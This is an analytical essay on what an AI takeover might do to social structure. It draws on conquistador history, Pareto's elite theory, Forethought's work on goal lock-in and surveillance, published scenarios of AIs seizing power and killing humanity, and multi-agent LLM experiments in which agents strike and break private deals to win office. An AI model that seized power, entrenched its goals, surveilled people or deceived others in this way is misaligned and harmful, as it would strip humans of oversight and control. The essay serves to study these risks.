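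Kokotajlo thinks that ships, steel, horses and guns explain only part of the conquistadors' success. He doubts that 500 local warriors, who knew the country better, would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He suggests that the conquistadors also had skill in strategy and diplomacy, learned from earlier conquests. They knew whom to befriend and when they could get away with breaking their word. An AI system with a moderate advantage in technology and cunning might therefore be able to take power, perhaps without robots. People with AI advisers could defeat people without them, and by the end the advisers could be the real rulers, using the people who obeyed them to put down everybody else.

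Critics objected that Kokotajlo had left out disease. Smallpox and other infections from Europe killed huge numbers of people in the Americas, so they argued that the Spaniards conquered societies that were already collapsing. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor, and two of his sons had just fought a civil war over the succession. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Albuquerque in Asia, and that even if it had cut the Native Americans' strength by nine-tenths, the Spaniards would still have been vastly outnumbered. One critic answered that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people also loses its chain of command, so its strength falls by much more than nine-tenths. He also thought Albuquerque was a poor example, because taking ports is much easier than conquering a civilisation.

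For a while Kokotajlo accepted that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but he withdrew the concession after reading three histories of the conquests. Other readers thought he had underrated technology, above all horses, which local armies had no time to learn how to fight. Japan is a different kind of counter-example, because it shows that a weaker side can avoid defeat when it understands what it is facing. In the 1850s it faced Western powers with far better technology, and it kept its independence by modernising quickly.

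On balance, the conquistadors show that a small force can take over a much larger society in favourable conditions, but not how often it would succeed, because Kokotajlo chose three successes, all from one era. He reasonably treats the clustering as evidence that luck was not the explanation, but it also suggests that the conditions were special.

Kokotajlo does not ask what kind of society the winners created, but if he is right about diplomacy, some of the old lords are likely to survive the first years after a takeover. A conqueror who wins with other people's soldiers has obligations to them. Cortés could not have taken the Aztec capital without many thousands of local allies, above all from Tlaxcala, whose people afterwards kept a good deal of self-government under Spanish rule. AI systems that took power with human help could have similar obligations.

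That arrangement may not last. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay suggested another precedent, Robert Clive's victory at Plassey in 1757. Clive, an officer of the English East India Company, won largely by persuading one of the Bengal ruler's commanders to change sides. The company made this commander the new ruler, leaving the throne in place. In 1765 it obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and in 1793 it rewrote the rules of landownership, giving tax-collecting landlords a secure title in return for a fixed payment. After one year the conquest would have looked like a narrow elite replacement, but after 36 years it had also changed the structure of society, although the new rulers had needed Bengal's revenue throughout.

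### How machines would differ from every conqueror

All these conquerors had too few people of their own to govern what they had taken. The Norman settlers numbered in the thousands, among perhaps two million English people, and could not run every manor. There were also too few Manchus to judge every lawsuit in China and too few Spaniards to count the men in every Andean village. Much of the continuity after conquests comes from this shortage, because the rulers kept English reeves, Chinese magistrates, Egyptian scribes and Andean lords whose work nobody else could do. AI systems that could copy themselves would have no such shortage. Local go-betweens did better than most people in nearly every one of these conquests, but in an AI takeover they could be among the first to lose their positions.

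The conquerors also became less foreign over time. Norman families married into English ones, and most Manchus eventually spoke Chinese. Their descendants had relatives, friends and property among the conquered, so the two sides shared some interests. The mamluks stayed foreign longer than most because they kept importing recruits, but even they raised families in Cairo and paid for mosques, schools and hospitals there. Machines could learn every local language immediately and still never have relatives among the people they ruled.

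Finally, all of these rulers needed either the people or the land, and they needed the land to be able to feed people. Settlers who drove out the inhabitants still protected the rivers and pastures they depended on, if only carelessly. No past conqueror could have ruled a country after permanently ruining its farmland, since he and his soldiers had to eat. A country that grew no food might still meet the needs of machines that run on electricity.

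## Whether machine rulers would behave like an elite

AI systems that ran a country would by definition be its ruling elite, but they might behave very differently from a human one. Pareto expected every elite to decay and lose its place to another, but he was describing people, who grow old, leave their positions to their children and quarrel with one another. The view that only the rulers would change treats AI systems as the next such elite, so it depends partly on how many of these traits they would share.

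### Why elites decay

Every human ruler eventually dies, and the successor may be less able or want something else. An AI system need not have a successor, because a computer can store it and run it again. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, cites conflicting evidence on how much this would matter. The economist Bryan Caplan argued that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, because if most dictators lose power to opponents rather than to old age, immortality would not help them much, but a regime that has already suppressed its opponents may change only when its leader dies.

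Inheritance causes a slower decline in an elite, because it fills posts with mediocre heirs. An AI government that needed another administrator could instead copy its best one, with every skill intact. But the copy could still go out of date. A system that ran the tax office well in one decade might run it badly in the next if the economy had changed and the system had learned nothing since.

Pareto's elites also had to recruit from below, but machine rulers could fill their posts with more machines. If they surpassed people at everything that matters in a struggle for power, only other AI systems could overthrow them. Newer models might then keep replacing older ones as the elite, without any human family rising or falling as a result.

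Copies of one system might quarrel less than the cousins in a royal family, depending on what they want. Copies that all want a country to produce more electricity can work together, but copies that each want to keep running may fight if there aren't enough computers for all of them. Forethought expects this kind of conflict among copies of human minds, because each would care about its own happiness. Systems from rival companies might have no goals in common.

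A king could dismiss a minister he distrusted, but human elites have never been able to alter one another's minds directly. An AI government could restore a disloyal AI minister to an earlier version, erasing whatever had made it disloyal. This would remove a common cause of palace coups. It would also make control over such alterations the most valuable power in the state, and rival systems could fight over it.

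### How a machine order could last

If machine rulers escaped decay, their order could outlast any human dynasty. A Forethought paper argues that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The paper calls this "lock-in", meaning that a wide range of possible futures shrinks to a much narrower one. It does not argue that lock-in is likely.

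The institution would first have to preserve its goals exactly. Computers can do this by storing several copies and using the version that most of them share. If each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that most are wrong is about 3 in 10,000 with three copies and about 1 in 100,000 with five. If the copies are on different continents, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

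The systems acting on these goals would then have to stay loyal to them while learning about a changing world. For an important decision, the institution could start up the original version of a system, tell it only what it needs to know and ask for its judgement. It could also give several copies the facts in different orders and let them discuss the answer. Fresh copies could supervise systems that had been working for years. If these safeguards seemed insufficient, the institution could forbid philosophy or stop technological progress altogether.

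Finally, the regime would have to prevent anyone else from overthrowing it. Forethought assumes an institution that already dominates the world militarily and economically, and asks what it would cost to have an AI system watch every person. In 2022, eight chips whose combined computing power probably matched or exceeded that of a human brain could be rented for $10 an hour. The world had far too few chips to watch everyone, but Forethought expects computing to become so cheap that constant surveillance would take only a small fraction of economic output.

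All of this assumes that people have learned to align AI, which means giving it the goals its designers intend. Forethought explicitly leaves aside whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. Machine rulers would need to solve the same problem, because any improved system they built might have different goals from theirs. They might be better at it than human developers, whose failure to solve it could be why the machines were in power. They could also avoid the problem by copying themselves unchanged and banning anything more capable, if they were willing to stop improving.

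Locking in the rulers' goals would make a social structure permanent only if those goals required that structure. A ruler that always wanted as much electricity as possible might keep the energy ministry for ten years and then replace it with something more efficient. A ruler with the goal of upholding today's property law would also preserve owners and courts.

### Drift, resistance and rivals

Forethought considers loyalty the least certain part of its argument. People seem to store their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, which is why new experiences can change what they want. If AI systems are similar, learning could gradually change their goals too, and Forethought admits it cannot identify and rule out every source of drift.

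One argument against the possibility of permanent machine rule is that if the rulers never change, the people they oppress will eventually find a weakness, and if they adapt fast enough to prevent this, they will not keep the same goals for ever. But rulers can change their methods without changing their goals, just as a customs service can search different lorries every week to outwit smugglers while still aiming only to collect duty. The argument holds only if learning new methods also tends to change goals, and nobody knows whether it would in advanced AI. The rulers might also adapt within hours to a trick that had taken people years to discover.

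Competition looks like a more serious threat to lock-in. If several AI powers were about equally strong, any that banned research to protect its goals would be overtaken by the others. Systems whose goals happened to help them win would gain influence, and something like Pareto's succession of elites would continue. Forethought suggests that rivals could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise between them, but each side would need to be sure that the other had not tampered with the design. How long a machine order lasted would therefore depend largely on whether systems with the same goals won outright.

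### AI systems as workers, owners and voters

Machines could also become dominant without forming a small ruling group. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes several ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans, as possibilities to avoid rather than predictions. In one, AI systems gain power mainly through the law and the market, and nobody intends to kill anyone.

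In this scenario, humanoid robots become common from 2027 as household and office assistants. Many people come to regard them as friends, partly because robots listen patiently and keep secrets. By 2028 or 2029 the public is arguing about whether robots are conscious, and many robots have been trained or asked to argue that they are. More and more countries give robots legal rights. AI systems advise politicians who have all but promised to follow the advice, and some countries later let AI systems hold office. Other countries ban owning sufficiently intelligent robots as a form of slavery.

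In 2030 unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons. They promise to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their original creators and supporters. They soon do almost all the work and most of the buying, and people become a minority of voters. Solar panels then become more profitable than crops, so farmland disappears. People protest, but they no longer have the money or votes to stop it, and most of those who survive the violence starve.

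These robots resemble a rising class more than a ruling elite. They outnumber people, own property and work, and no human owner lives off most of their labour. Class relations would be entirely different, because most people would neither work nor own anything that earned an income, although offices and laws might change little, since elections, unions and courts all continue. Under elite theory, a small group of robots could still lead the rest, but Critch and Tsimerman don't discuss this.

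Elections might not work if voters can be copied. If a town with 10,000 human voters gave every AI system with legal rights a vote, anyone who could pay for enough computers could start 10,001 copies the night before an election and win it. Legislators would have to decide whether copies count as one voter or many, and they might refuse AI systems the vote for this reason alone.

Other steps in the scenario are also doubtful. People would still be in the majority when they decided whether to give machines the vote, and they could protect machines from cruelty without letting them vote. It is also unclear why robots that had promised their earnings to charity would let people starve.

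Critch and Tsimerman also describe an "AGI oligarchy" that does resemble an elite. Two AI systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. Less than half of humanity accepts them as its government, but this side wins a world war with the systems' help. The survivors live pleasantly under the two systems until the systems have built an economy that doesn't need people and begin using living things, including humans, as raw material.

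### Institutions learned from human writing

AI systems might rebuild human institutions even if they did not need them, because language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, which is full of managers, elections, taxes and promotions. Systems that had to organise a million copies of themselves might appoint department heads simply because the organisations they had read about had them. Critch and Tsimerman similarly suppose that AI trained to imitate people acquires some human desires to survive and thrive.

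Learning from human writing makes some continuity more likely at first, but that writing also covers communes, civil wars and the abolition of government. A model could imitate any of these, depending on its instructions and later training. Many institutions also solve problems that arise from human limits. Organisations have layers of managers partly because one person can supervise only a few others, and pensions because people grow old. AI systems with different limits would have reasons to abandon these arrangements once they had tried something that worked better.

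It is hard to tell from experiments whether a model has invented an institution or reproduced one from its training data. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey of the field, mentions a simulation called *Artificial Leviathan* that placed AI agents in a world inspired by Thomas Hobbes's political theory. If agents in such a world agree to obey a sovereign, they may have discovered the advantages of government or be repeating what Hobbes wrote.

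### Conventions among AI agents

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether groups of language models could develop a shared custom without a leader. In most of their experiments, 24 copies of the same model played a naming game. The computer paired two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Each agent gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Agents remembered their last five games, but nobody told them they belonged to a larger group.

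Every group agreed on a single letter, and groups of three of the four models tested did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference. In a test with only the letters Q and M, agents with no memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is consistent with chance, but by their third game they chose it 56.3 per cent of the time.

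The researchers then added agents that always used the losing letter. The share of these agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2 to 67 per cent of the group, depending on the model and the letter. Groups of one model abandoned the weaker letter without any of these agents present. This matters for lock-in because it suggests that testing AI systems one at a time may not reveal how a population of them will change.

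Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced the known result. Flint Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the agents could not have learned from any text which letter to settle on. When asked, the models also said they were playing against a single partner, so they were not reproducing what they had read about populations. The reply is convincing for the naming game but would be much less so for an experiment on hierarchy, because human writing contains very clear expectations about how bosses and subordinates behave.

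### Managers, elections and inequality

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studied hierarchy more directly. Five agents received 20 tokens each per round and decided how many to put into a common fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Every five rounds, the group elected a manager, who could reward or punish the others.

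Groups of agents that all used the same model never replaced their first elected manager in 27 elections, while mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48. Agents who opposed the manager split their votes among several challengers. When the post came with a salary of 5 tokens, five of the six models offered private deals to win or keep it, compared with two when it was unpaid. Agents kept only 18 per cent of the traceable deals.

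This is a poor test of Pareto's theory, although it looks like an entrenched elite. In a group of identical agents, no challenger is more capable than the incumbent, so his theory gives no reason to expect a change of leader. The voting rule also favoured the incumbent. Seyedin and colleagues ran each setup only five times and warn against relying on small differences.

A majority can also entrench itself. In one experiment in *LLM Economist* (2025), three agents repeatedly elected one of themselves to set taxes. Two of them kept choosing each other, which left the third about 25 per cent worse off.

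Inequality can arise even without a post to fight over. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, recorded more than 1.5 million interactions in groups of 8 to 512 agents that worked on coding, planning and other tasks. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, with the same tools and instructions. In the largest groups, the most active tenth still contributed about 24 percentage points more than an equal share. Venkatesh and Cui explain this with a formula for the chance that agents will take up a particular claim, *i*, next:

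P(i) = x_i^β / Σ_j x_j^β

Here x_i is the number of times agents have already responded to the claim, and the sum covers all available claims. If β is 0, every claim is equally likely to attract the next response, and if β is 1, a claim with ten responses is ten times as likely to attract it as a claim with one. Agents whose early claims happened to attract attention therefore stayed central. This "elite" came from a head start, rather than from the differences in ability to which Pareto traced elites. However, its members did more of the work and did not own anything or give orders.

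*Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) describes a similar preference for agents that are already prominent. This preference made groups more accurate when the prominent agents were also the most reliable, but errors by central agents spread further.

The experiment that looks most like a human society is also the hardest to interpret. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated village of 18 agents that ran for 30 rounds. The village developed stable jobs, unequal authority and a centre dominated by families. In one version, only 6.9 per cent of proposals about how to divide the work went from one family to the other. But the researchers had created the two families, with six members each, and had designed the agents to feel emotions and judge one another morally.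 The result shows that models can act like villagers when researchers assign them families, but not that AI systems would invent families of their own.

### From small games to a society

Design choices also make other studies hard to interpret. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) reports a shifting hierarchy among 9 to 25 agents in sessions of about an hour, but raises the possibility that the experiment's follower counts and rankings produced it. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) argues that a simulation's results depend on its rules as well as its agents, so the same agents may behave differently in a market with other rules. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), the fate of a shared resource depended largely on the most powerful agent, but the researchers had made the agents unequal from the start.

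Studies of newer models can also have small samples. *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) used 30 GPT-6 Luna agents, which could govern themselves or hand decisions to a central authority. It ran only five matched pairs of simulations, so it presents its findings as descriptive.

Even a large and careful experiment of this kind would be weak evidence about rule over a society. Seyedin and colleagues instructed each agent to maximise its own earnings, whereas the goals of machine rulers would come from their training and might have nothing to do with earnings. Their game lasts 20 rounds, and the losers cannot starve, emigrate or revolt. The stakes are also much lower than in government, where misjudging an opponent may mean losing a war rather than some tokens.

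The games also leave out much of what would distinguish machine rulers from human ones. The managers in Seyedin and colleagues' study could not copy themselves to win a vote, restore a disloyal worker to an earlier version or cancel the next election. An experiment that let agents do these things would be a better guide to machine rule than more elections under fixed rules.
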